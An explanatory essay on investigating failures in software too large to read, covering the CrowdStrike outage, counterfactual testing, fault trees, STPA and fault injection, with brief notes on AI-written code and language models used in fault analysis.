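# Finding the cause of failures in software too large for one person to read

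## What it means to find the cause of a software failure

Investigating a software failure means finding out why a computer system didn't behave as it should have. Engineers do this every day, when a website stops responding or a test breaks, and they usually know the program well. Accident investigators, courts and regulators may face a program with millions of lines, written over many years by hundreds of people, none of whom understands all of it. The investigators still have to name a cause, because someone must decide what to repair and sometimes who pays.

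### Faults, errors and failures

People use "bug", "error" and "crash" more or less interchangeably in everyday speech, which causes confusion when they disagree about a cause. The usual technical definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which built on committee work begun in 1980. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so calling something a fault means making a judgment about what caused the error.

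A fault can sit in a system for years without effect. Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant until some input activates it and it produces an error. The error may spread from component to component, or disappear when the program overwrites the bad value. Many errors never become visible from outside the system. When an error does become visible, the system fails, and its failure is a fault for any larger system that relied on the failed one.

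The Windows crash of 19 July 2024 involved the whole chain. The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Falcon's sensor includes a driver that runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a bad memory access can stop the whole machine, not just one program. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor new detection rules as data files, without changing its code. One of these files sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

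CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new version of the sensor in February 2024. That version introduced a type of rule for spotting attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of the rule type listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed the rules supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked that value up. The twelve automated test cases also had a wildcard there. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a real comparison in field 21. At the next notification from Windows, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry from a list of 20, picked up whatever lay beyond the end of the list, used it as a memory address, and crashed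 the machine.

The mismatch between 21 and 20 was a fault, and so was the missing check against reading past the end of the list. Both were dormant for about five months, until the July rule and the Windows notification together activated them. The error was the bad address, which the sensor held for only a few instructions before the error caused a failure.

### Why nobody can simply read the program

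Reading all the code may not reveal such a mistake, even when done slowly. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed 617 programs from a training method in which developers review their own work. They found that reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or less caught somewhat more than half of the defects.

At that rate, one person would need 1,400 hours, or about eight months of work, to read 280,000 lines, which is about the size of the software in the dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle. A hundred million lines would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A team can finish sooner by dividing the code, but then no member has read all of it. Someone new to the program will also probably do worse than a developer checking code they have just written.

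Reading line by line also misses many faults that arise from interactions between parts of a program. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is 45 pairs for 10 parts, 4,950 for 100, and nearly half a million for 1,000. The number of larger combinations grows even faster. The CrowdStrike fault was a mismatch between two parts. A reviewer who saw only the definition with its 21 fields, or only the code with its 20 values, would have had no reason to object.

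AI has made the problem worse, since it now writes much of the code and fewer people have read any given part of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which management set a goal of doubling output with AI. The share of code changes that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines over the same period. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than six years of full-time work to read the added code.

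These numbers measure review, which is a proxy for understanding. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely. He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so the code did not obviously get worse. They also chose a company unusually keen on AI. But Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, reports the same shift. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of newly merged code above 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September the share was over 90%, according to the company's stock-market filing, as summarised in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The filing does not define a "contribution", as Montoro points out, so the 90% is hard to interpret exactly. The filing also puts the daily code per engineer at more than 45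 times the 2024 level. If reading one engineer's daily output took ten minutes in 2024, it would take more than seven and a half hours now. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed changes.

Investigators used to be able to save time by asking whoever wrote the suspect part. When an AI wrote the code and no human examined it closely, there may be nobody to ask. An AI model can reread the code and propose an explanation, but someone then has to test the explanation.

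### Cause as a counterfactual

Investigators therefore need a notion of cause that works without full comprehension. The one they mostly rely on is counterfactual: a condition caused a failure if, had that condition been different and everything else the same, the failure would not have happened. This translates directly into a procedure, the counterfactual test. Change the one suspect, hold the rest fixed, run the system again and see whether it still fails. Whoever runs the test need not know how the rest of the program works, only that it is the same in both runs. (The procedure does assume that there is some separate thing to change, which is less clear when a system learned its behaviour in training.)

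The definition is too broad on its own, because the July crash also required Windows to notify the sensor and the computer to be switched on. For an investigator, a root cause is a condition that someone can act on and whose removal would have prevented the failure. CrowdStrike's analysis contains six findings of roughly this kind, each with at least one remedy. The right-hand column below is inferred from the company's account.

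| Finding | Remedy | Likely effect, had it been in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values when the sensor was built | A check at build time | The mismatch surfaces before release |
| The sensor did not check the length of the list | A length check, and a 21st value | No read past the end, so no crash |
| Tests had only a wildcard in field 21 | Tests with a real criterion in every field | The crash happens during development |
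| The program that validates new rules assumed 21 inputs | A ban on anything but a wildcard in field 21 | The validator rejects the July rule |
| A stress test of one trial rule stood in for tests of later ones | A test of every new rule | The crash happens before release |
| New rules lacked a staged release | Release to successively larger groups | Some machines crash, most do not |

With staged release, in the last row, the first computer to receive the file would still have crashed, but the total number of crashed computers would have been far below 8 million. Whether the lack of staged release counts as a cause depends on whether the investigator is trying to explain the crash of one machine or the worldwide outage, so it helps to settle that before arguing about causes.

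The counterfactual test can also miss a real cause. Suppose a controller has two separate faults, and on the day in question each was enough to cut the power. The power still fails if only one is repaired, so testing the faults one at a time wrongly rules out both. Avižienis and colleagues note that system failures often turn out to come from several coexisting faults, so this is a practical worry. The remedy is to remove suspected faults in combination as well as singly, which takes more runs.

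Most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive. They become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. One clean run after a repair may therefore be due to chance, and is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a failure occurs independently in a fraction p of runs, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n even when the repair did nothing. For a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs, that probability falls below 5% only after about 300 clean runs.

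### "Could have caused" and "did cause"

Suppose the test succeeds on a laboratory bench, so the system fails with the fault and works without it. This establishes that the fault could have caused the failure under investigation, meaning that some combination of inputs and internal state in the system leads from the fault to this kind of failure. The claim that the fault did cause the failure means that such a combination arose on the day of the failure, and that the failure would not have happened without the fault.

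If a computer running the February version of the sensor had crashed in March 2024, an expert could have correctly shown that two faults in that version, the mismatch and the missing length check, can crash Windows. But those faults would have played no part in the March crash, because no rule in circulation at the time used field 21.

Showing that a fault did cause a particular failure, and not only that it could have, takes evidence from that failure. When Windows crashes, it can save a crash dump, a record of memory and processor state at that moment. CrowdStrike published its analysis of a representative dump from the July 2024 crashes. The dump shows that the company's own driver made the bad memory access. A processor register holds the position of the entry the driver tried to read, the 21st, but the list in memory has only 20 valid entries, followed by a value that does not point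 to valid memory. If the proposed explanation is correct, all these details must be present, and a different cause would be unlikely to produce them all.

Many failures leave no such record. The investigator may then have good evidence that one or more faults could have caused the failure, but no way to show that any of them did. A failed attempt at reproduction doesn't rule out a fault either, because an elusive fault may have become active once, under conditions that nobody knows how to recreate.

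### The objection that there is no root cause

Some engineers think it is a mistake to look for the cause of a failure. John Allspaw, who worked in web operations, argued in 2012 on his blog, Kitchen Soap, that for complex systems "there is no root cause". Following the safety researcher Richard Cook, he held that such failures need several contributing conditions, each necessary but sufficient only together. He objected to picturing an accident as a row of dominoes, and to methods that encourage this, such as the Five Whys, in which investigators start from the outcome and ask "why?" repeatedly until they reach an origin. He allowed that the Five Whys can get people thinking, but he thought people are drawn to a single cause for bad reasons. Managers want a quick answer and perhaps someone to punish, engineers want the discomfort to end, and the real story is too complicated to hold in one's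 head. The search then tends to stop at the last human action.

Allspaw's argument seems right as a criticism of how organisations write up their failures. CrowdStrike itself blamed a "confluence" of issues. The argument is much weaker against the counterfactual test, which checks whether a condition was necessary by asking whether the failure would have happened without it. An investigation can name five causes and test each of them. The argument does rule out calling any one of them "the root cause", or assuming that the work is finished once one of them is repaired.

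This reply leaves two parts of the objection unanswered. Allspaw warned that hindsight leads people to make counterfactual claims such as "if only we had paid attention", which are easy to assert but impossible to test by experiment. He also insisted that organisational conditions deserve at least as much scrutiny as technical ones, and the test is hard to apply to them. Although an engineer can add a length check to CrowdStrike's sensor and rerun it in an afternoon, nobody can rerun the spring of 2024 to see whether a different testing culture at the company would have prevented the failure. Claims about such conditions may well be true, but they rest on judgement and on comparison with other organisations, so a careful investigator will mark them as weaker than claims about a cause that has passed an experimental test.

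### The usual order of an investigation

In practice, an investigator usually lists the candidate causes, narrows the list, intervenes on those that remain, and confirms the result. The list should include hardware, data, operators and the specification as well as the code, since an investigator is unlikely to test a cause that nobody thought of. Because experiments take a lot of effort, the investigator first uses existing evidence to discard candidates. A good record can rule out most of them at once, as the crash dump did when it pointed to a single instruction in a single driver. Intervening on the remaining candidates is the counterfactual test. If the failure persists, the investigator goes back to the list or tries removing several candidates together.

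People under pressure skip confirming the cause. Restoring the suspected cause should bring the failure back. The explanation should also account for facts that nobody used to construct it, such as why a fault introduced in February did no harm until July. Engineers can also use a correct explanation to decide where else to look. CrowdStrike used its new build-time check to search every other rule type, on every platform, for the same mismatch, and found none.

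## Fault trees: listing the ways a failure could happen

An investigator who lists candidate causes from memory will forget some of them. A fault tree makes the list more systematic. The analyst writes the failure at the top of a page, writes under it the events that could directly cause it, and does the same for each of those events until the remaining events need no further explanation. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the method in 1962, in a safety analysis of the launch controls for the Minuteman missile, according to lecture slides by Rausand (2005). NASA adopted the method late. According to the foreword of its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project gave such a low probability of a successful moon mission that the agency avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident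 of 1986.

### Building the tree

Two kinds of gate connect the events. The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

The analyst first has to define the top event, including the conditions under which it counts as a failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts get this wrong "a surprising number of times", which makes the rest of the tree wrong too. In the CrowdStrike case, the crash of one computer and the worldwide outage would be different top events, each with its own tree.

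After that, the main rule is to take small steps. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to "the water company has turned off the supply" will overlook the pipes and valves in between. The analyst can stop extending the tree once it shows which parts depend on one another and has reached events for which failure data exist. According to the handbook, more trees go too deep than stay too shallow. A single valve has over a hundred parts, and listing them all makes the valve itself hard to find in the tree.

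Suppose a furnace's controller reads the temperature from two sensors and can work with either one alone. Both sensors draw power from the same supply.

```
No temperature reading while the furnace is on
└─ AND
   ├─ Channel 1 is silent
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Sensor 1 fails (A)
   │     └─ Power supply fails (S)
   └─ Channel 2 is silent
      └─ OR
         ├─ Sensor 2 fails (B)
         └─ Power supply fails (S)
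```

### Cut sets and probabilities

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes the tree as algebra, with a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, and multiplies out:

T = (A + S) · (B + S) = A·B + A·S + S·B + S·S

S·S equals S, and the terms A·S and S·B add nothing because S is enough without A or B. This leaves T = A·B + S, so the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {S}. The power supply can disable both channels by itself, even though the drawing seems to show that two things must always go wrong. Nobody would see this by eye in a tree with hundreds of events, so software does the algebra.

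If the inputs to an AND gate are independent, the probability of its output is the product of their probabilities. For an OR gate with two independent inputs, it is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)·P(B). When the probabilities are small, their sum is close enough, and it is never too low. Suppose each sensor fails within a year with probability 0.001 and the supply with probability 0.00001. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, and adding the supply's probability gives 0.000011 for the top event.

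The weak point in this is the word "independently". The two sensors may come from the same faulty batch, the same technician may have installed both of them wrongly, or the same heat may ruin them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that strike its twin at the same time. If that fraction is 5%, the sums become:

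- both fail from a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- both fail separately: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- both fail, either way: ≈ 0.000051

This is about fifty times the figure for independent failures. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which has to come from records of similar equipment, and it doubles if the true fraction is 10%. A third sensor of the same kind would hardly help if shared causes disable all three. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues with three components and a beta factor of only 1%, the shared cause is 10,000 times as likely as three separate failures. They call top-event probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious", because such a number generally means the analyst has missed a likelier way for the failure to happen.

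### Working backwards after an accident

After a failure, investigators can use the same numbers to decide where to look first. If the furnace controller lost its temperature reading, the three explanations compare as follows.

| Explanation | Probability in a year | Share of all such failures |
|---|---|---|
| A shared cause disables both sensors | 0.00005 | 82% |
| The power supply fails | 0.00001 | 16% |
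| The sensors fail separately | 0.0000009 | 1.5% |

These shares only give a sensible order for checking the branches. The investigator then uses evidence from the day of the failure to rule branches out. For example, a voltage log that shows steady power rules out S. Ruling out one input to an AND gate is enough to rule out the event above it, but with an OR gate the investigator has to rule out every input.

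NASA used fault trees on a large scale after the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003. Six teams drew trees for the shuttle's major components, and a seventh drew one for interactions between them. The tree for the orbiter alone had 234 elements, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Fault Tree Closure Summary* (2003). Software was among the possible causes, with separate entries for bad logic and for bad input data in navigation and in flight control. The Board marked many higher elements as open only because an element below them was still open.

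The Board left many elements of the fault tree open. Its companion list, *Fault Tree Elements Not Closed* (2003), sorts them by how likely each was to have contributed to the accident. The ten likely elements concern debris from the external tank and the damage it did to the wing. The twelve possible ones include a hit by a micrometeoroid or a piece of orbital debris, although the Board put the chance of one striking the wing's leading edge at 1 in 13,800. A bird strike during ascent stayed open as an unlikely contributor because the only evidence against it was that photographs and video had not recorded one. The Board reached its conclusion partly by elimination and partly from positive evidence, provided by launch photography and onboard sensors, that foam from the tank had struck the left wing.

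Elimination also works only on causes that are in the tree, and Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a fault tree covers the faults its analyst considers realistic. Some causes are also hard to represent as events that either happened or did not. In a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduces, the Board gave budgets, compromises and changing priorities as much weight as the foam, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would "close" a changing priority.

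Two other ways of listing causes are common. A fishbone diagram has the problem at its head and candidate causes along bones for categories such as people, equipment, materials and methods. It is quick to draw and helps a group of specialists contribute, but it has no gates, so it doesn't show which causes must coincide. NASA's engineers used fishbones as well as a fault tree on Toyota's throttle. Failure mode and effects analysis runs in the opposite direction to a fault tree. The analyst takes each component in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and works out what each would do to the system. In the handbook's example, two amplifiers run in parallel and each fails with probability 0.001. In 90% of its failures an amplifier goes dead, which is harmless because the other keeps working. The analyst treats the remaining 10% as fatal to the system, so the chance that a single failure brings it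 down is 0.0002. This is a good way to catch a component that nobody suspected, but it considers failures one at a time, so it would miss the pair of sensors. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against combining several such analyses and calling the result a fault tree.

### Trees for program code

Nancy Leveson and Peter Harvey extended the method to program code in 1983. Their software fault tree starts from a dangerous output and works backwards through the program, one statement at a time. Each type of statement has a template. For "if C then X else Y", the template is an OR gate over two AND gates: either C was true and X led to the dangerous output, or C was false and Y did. For an assignment, the analysis moves back to whatever supplied the assigned value. The template for a loop includes a branch for the case in which the loop never runs.

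Suppose the furnace controller contains these two lines:

```
1  if reading_available then temp = new_reading else temp = last_reading
2  if temp < 900 then heater = ON else heater = OFF
```

The dangerous output is that the heater is on while the furnace is above 900 degrees. The analyst begins at line 2. The "else" part can only switch the heater off, which contradicts the dangerous output, so the analyst closes that branch. For the "then" part to produce the dangerous output, temp must be below 900 while the furnace is above 900. Line 1 allows this in two ways. A sensor may read too low, or there may be no new reading and the program may still be using the last one, from before the furnace passed 900. The second path begins with the top event of the hardware tree above, and it reveals a design fault in which the controller can lose its sensors and keep heating based on an old reading.

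If every branch ends in a contradiction, the code as written cannot produce the dangerous output. This method is attractive for large programs because the analyst can ignore any code that doesn't affect the heater. But it can be difficult to work out which code that is. The basic templates also assume that statements run in order. An analyst who looks only at lines 1 and 2 will miss any other task that can change temp between them.

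### The number on a software leaf

Hardware fault trees usually include failure probabilities, and analysts have often tried to assign them to software too. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe one such attempt for a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that had given several patients massive overdoses. In a later safety analysis, the manufacturer assigned every software event the same failure rate, 0.0001 per hour, and justified this by the software's past performance. Many of the trees included a computer malfunction as a cause, so their results depended on this number. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning the same rate to every type of failure in a car.

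The objection would still hold with a better number. Sensors wear out, and identical ones wear out at different times, but a design fault in a program causes no trouble until its trigger occurs, and then it acts every time. CrowdStrike's mismatched field caused no trouble for five months, so a failure rate estimated in June 2024 would have been close to zero. On 19 July, the new rule crashed millions of machines. Redundancy doesn't help much either, because two computers that run the same program on the same inputs will fail together, which amounts to a beta factor close to 100%.

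People who do assign probabilities to software failures reply that the trigger arrives more or less at random, so the rate describes how often ordinary use runs into the fault. That seems right as long as use stays the same, but use changed on 19 July. Low rates also take a long time to demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.0001 per hour takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion per hour takes about three billion hours.

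The tree remains useful without the number. Leveson and Turner agree with the manufacturer that it showed which single failures and which combinations could harm a patient. The manufacturer also hired a consultant to inspect the critical code, who found no path to a wrong result in the functions that steered the beam and selected its energy, but could not vouch for them with high confidence, partly because the code was so complex. The manufacturer therefore added interlocks that work independently of the computer. In effect, this meant treating the software leaf as certain to fail and checking whether anything else would prevent harm. After an accident the number matters even less, because the investigator wants to know whether the path exists and whether the evidence fits it.

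### Accidents in which no part broke

Leveson later came to see a more basic problem with fault trees than their numbers. In her view, they date from a time when accidents happened because something broke, and they draw analysts' attention away from accidents in which every part did what its designers had asked. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most probably, the jolt of the legs unfolding made their sensors signal a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors were known to produce such signals, and the software followed its written requirements.

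Her alternative is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including operators and managers, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For every command, the analyst asks whether it would be hazardous to omit it, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these things, often because its model of the system is wrong. For the lander, the analyst would immediately see that shutting the engines off too early is hazardous, and would then ask what could make the software register a landing before it happened. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the same ideas to an accident that has already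 happened. The investigator draws the control structure as it was, asks why each controller's actions made sense to it at the time, and then looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole.

Defenders of fault trees can answer that a tree can include events in which no part is broken. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a drawbridge that works perfectly but opens at the wrong moment because the operator gave the command then. That event still goes in the tree. The page on software fault trees in NASA's software engineering handbook, which draws heavily on Leveson's earlier work, likewise describes the analysis as covering errors "or even normal functioning". An analyst who worked back in small steps from "engines stop before landing" would reach "software receives a touchdown signal in flight" without using STPA.

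That answers the claim that trees cannot represent such accidents, but it is less convincing about what analysts do in practice. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts not to model wrong actions that people take unprompted, because there are too many to list, and generally to leave out conditions outside the design limits. They also advise cutting feedback loops, so that the tree does not show a system causing its own failure. These are reasonable ways to keep a tree finite, but they remove much of what Leveson wants analysts to examine.

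The few comparisons of these methods' results are inconsistent. In an experiment reported by Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner in 2015, 21 students applied fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis and STPA to a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision avoidance system. STPA produced more software safety requirements but took beginners longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on one collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both. Neither study can settle which method is better, since a longer list of requirements is only better if the extra items correspond to real dangers. It seems sensible to use a tree when the failure is definite and the parts are known, and to add STPA or CAST when the suspected cause is how the parts, or the people, work together.

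### Language models and fault trees

Drawing a large fault tree takes a team of specialists a long time, so researchers have tested whether language models can help. *CAMB* (2025), a set of tests about civil aviation maintenance, includes a task in which a model extends a partial fault tree. The model is given the first levels of a finished tree, along with some specialist knowledge for harder items, and has to propose the events on the next level. Human graders give each answer zero, one or two points, depending on how well it matches the original tree. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) covers a related skill, using fault trees to track and analyse malfunctions.

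Completing the next level of a finished tree is easier than drafting one for a new system, where the model must also choose the top event and decide where to stop. The marking scheme in *CAMB* would also give no credit for a real cause missing from the original tree, although finding one would be the model's most valuable contribution to an investigation. A wrong suggestion takes investigators time to rule out, but a cause that nobody lists may never be found. This favours using a model to add branches to a tree that people have drawn, and leaving the decision to close a branch to someone who has looked at the evidence.

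## Physical testing and fault injection

Investigators keep a branch of a fault tree open until they have evidence to close it. When nobody can read all the code, much of that evidence has to come from running the system, either unmodified or with a fault deliberately introduced. A physical test runs the program together with its hardware, including code that no investigator has read, but it covers only the conditions that testers thought to create, and only for as long as the test lasts.

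### Testing the real parts

Engineers usually begin with a bench rig, which connects the real controller to its real sensors and motors and simulates everything else. For a car's throttle, the pedal and the throttle valve would be real, and the engine and the road would be simulated. Engineers can use the rig to repeat a few seconds of driving thousands of times, measure voltages that a car never records, and swap one part while keeping the rest. This makes it easy to test whether a failure would still happen if one thing were different.

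They can also stress the parts by exposing them to strong radio fields, sending electrical bursts along the cables, or letting the supply voltage sag and recover, to find any part that normally works but has very little margin. But almost any part will fail under enough stress. Some throttle components failed during electromagnetic tests of Toyotas, but according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the test conditions were unlikely in ordinary driving and none of the failures made a car accelerate.

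Investigators take suspect parts apart last, because disassembly can't be undone. In October 2008 an Airbus A330, Qantas Flight 72, twice pitched nose-down off Western Australia, injuring more than a hundred people. Investigators suspected one of the aircraft's air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which supply the flight-control computers with data on speed, altitude and angle. The unit had sent brief spikes of false data. Interference Technology reported that investigators would finish testing the unit for electromagnetic interference before they opened it, since disassembly could disturb the hardware, and would then test its modules separately. They also made test flights in the same aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, none of these tests revealed an anomaly that might explain the pitch-downs.

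The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* attributes the spikes to a processor that probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, after a rare trigger of unknown type. The ATSB knew of only three such episodes in 128 million hours of operation, so an average unit on a bench would need nearly 5,000 years to produce one. Testing did not reveal the trigger, even though two of the three episodes involved the unit under test, as FlightGlobal noted. The investigation did find a cause that could be fixed, a design limitation in the flight-control computers that let some of the spikes through, and the manufacturer redesigned the algorithm.

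### The steps of a fault injection experiment

Once engineers know what the false data looks like, they can send the same spikes to a flight-control computer and see whether it pushes the aircraft's nose down, without waiting for a unit to produce them. This technique, called fault injection, works for any fault that someone can imitate.

*Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012), written by University of Virginia engineers for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a fault injection experiment by its faults, activations, readouts and measures. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues give a good example in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (2003), where they tested MARS, an experimental control computer from Vienna made up of several nodes. Each node is supposed to be "fail-silent",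 meaning that if something goes wrong inside it, it sends either nothing or a message that the receivers can recognise as bad.

Experimenters first choose the faults, including where and when each one occurs and how long it lasts. A computer has far more possible faults than anyone could try, so they usually draw a random sample. They then need a workload, because a fault in a routine that never runs has no effect. MARS ran a program for keeping a ball rolling in a circle on a tilting plate, with simulated camera data in place of a real ball.

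To get their readings, Arlat and colleagues ran a node with an injected fault alongside one without, and had a third node compare their messages. The fault was the only intended difference between the two nodes, so each run was a counterfactual test. This method works only if two fault-free nodes always send matching messages, which the team checked in long runs without injected faults.

Experimenters use the readings to sort the runs by outcome. In some runs the fault never becomes active. In others it produces an error that the system detects and survives, an error that disappears unnoticed, or a failure. Experimenters have to decide how long to watch each run, since a fault with no visible effect after a minute may be harmless or may have left an error in memory that could cause a failure later.

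### Coverage and its margin of error

The usual measure is coverage, the share of injected faults that the system handles. If the experimenter draws n faults at random and the runs are independent, the estimate and its approximate 95% confidence interval are:

Ĉ = faults handled / faults injected

Ĉ ± 1.96 · √(Ĉ(1 − Ĉ)/n)

If a system handles 980 of 1,000 faults, its coverage is 98%, with an interval from 97.1% to 98.9%. But if 400 of the faults counted as handled never became active, they didn't test the system. Excluding them leaves 580 handled out of 600, or 96.7%.

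The formula breaks down when the system handles every fault, because the interval then has zero width, as if 1,000 successes proved perfection. A better approach is to ask how high the miss rate p could be before a clean result would be surprising. Setting the probability of n clean runs in a row to 5% gives:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system that handles all of 1,000 injected faults therefore has coverage above about 99.7%, at the same confidence. NRC's report also gives a rule of thumb that 1,000 injections are enough to show coverage of 99.9%. That seems too lenient, since 1,000 injections without a miss support the claim with only 63% confidence. Reaching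 95% takes about 3,000.

A random sample can also mislead if real faults are not equally likely. Suppose half the faults on the list are of a common type and half are of a rare type, and the system handles 99.9% of the common faults and 90% of the rare ones. Injecting both types equally gives a coverage of about 95%. If the common type makes up 95% of the faults in service, the true figure is 99.4%. The University of Virginia team suspected that errors are usually on the safe side like this, underestimating coverage, because designers protect against the faults they see most often, but the team found no study that had checked.

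Coverage alone does not give a failure rate, because the experimenter decides how often faults occur. To get a failure rate, engineers multiply the fault rate from field records by the share of faults that the system misses. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, developed a method for combining the two. If faults occur once in 10,000 hours and coverage is above 99.9%, they should cause a failure less than once in 10 million hours. Engineers could support that claim with field records and 3,000 injections in which the system missed no faults. Without injection, they would need 30 million hours of operation without a failure. This saving of time is the main attraction of fault injection, although the calculation covers only the kinds of fault that were injected.

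### Hardware, memory, code and messages

Engineers can inject faults at several levels of a system, with different advantages.

| Place | Typical method | What it imitates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Radiation, forced signals on a chip's pins, electromagnetic bursts | Particle strikes, bad contacts, interference | Needs special equipment, often hard to aim or repeat |
| Memory | Flipping bits in stored code or data | A hardware fault that has already corrupted memory | Misses some circuits, and many flips have no effect |
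| Code | Changing or deleting a statement | A programmer's mistake | Hard to know which mistakes are realistic |
| Messages | Dropping, delaying or altering them | Network trouble, a crashed service | Does not imitate mistakes inside a service |

Arlat and colleagues tried four fault-injection methods on the same computer. When they exposed a processor to radiation from californium-252, which flips bits inside the chip, the node sometimes sent wrong messages. This happened in 0.5% of cases even when the node ran every task twice and compared the answers, which should have caught any brief fault. The team suspected that part of the chip had become stuck and was corrupting both runs in the same way. When they added a third run with a known answer, it caught 0.8% of the errors and the wrong messages stopped. This fits their explanation, but they pointed out that the change to the software might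 itself have removed the problem.

The other physical methods were less productive. Forcing signals onto the pins of chips produced 3,266 errors but only three wrong messages. Electromagnetic bursts were hard to reproduce because a slight change of voltage could change the results significantly. When the team aimed the bursts at the processor, almost all the detected errors were false interrupts, signals that tell the processor to pause its current task and handle something else.

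Flipping bits in memory was cheap and precise, but up to 42% of the flips in data had no visible effect. The results also resembled those of the physical methods only in part. With all the node's defences switched on, message checksums and repeated tasks caught more than 95% of the errors from flipped data, but less than 4% of the errors from any physical method. In the physical tests, checks built into the hardware did most of the work. An engineer who had flipped only data bits would have concluded that the hardware checks hardly mattered. Flips in the program's code came closer to the physical results. (Engineers can flip bits in the stored numbers of a neural network too.)

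Injected faults used to come from hand-written rules, such as "delete this call", but language models can now write them too. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, compared the two approaches on OpenStack, a large open-source program for running cloud data centres. They used a rule-based tool, ProFIPy, and two language models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, further trained on 5,007 real Python bugs. In each of 122 runs, they altered one function, then started a virtual machine, attached a disk, wrote and read data, rebooted the machine and deleted everything.

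ProFIPy, DeepSeek and Qwen caused visible failures about equally often in the 37 functions that all three had altered, with 19 failures for ProFIPy, 18 for DeepSeek and 22 for Qwen. But the kinds of failure differed. In the 20 of these functions that belong to Nova, OpenStack's computing service, ProFIPy's faults crashed the service once, DeepSeek's six times and Qwen's five times. ProFIPy caused seven silent failures, in which OpenStack reports success but delivers something unusable, compared with two for DeepSeek and four for Qwen. These numbers are small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek's share of crashes, over all 21 of its Nova runs, is 14% to 50%. The silent failures are still a reason not to rely on status reports alone. In one run OpenStack reported that it had attached a disk, and only an attempt to write to the disk revealed that it didn't work.

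### Breaking live services on purpose

A test bench can't reproduce the traffic of a large website, so some companies inject faults into the live service. Around 2010 Netflix began to use a program called Chaos Monkey, which switched off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. The practice grew into chaos engineering, which Ali Basiri and colleagues at Netflix described in 2016. The experimenter picks a measure of normal operation, such as the number of videos that viewers start each second, and predicts that it will hold steady despite the fault. Ideally, only a small group of users is exposed to the fault, a similar group serves as a control, and the experiment stops if the measure drops. This tests a suspected cause under real conditions, but no investigator could justify doing it on an aircraft carrying passengers.

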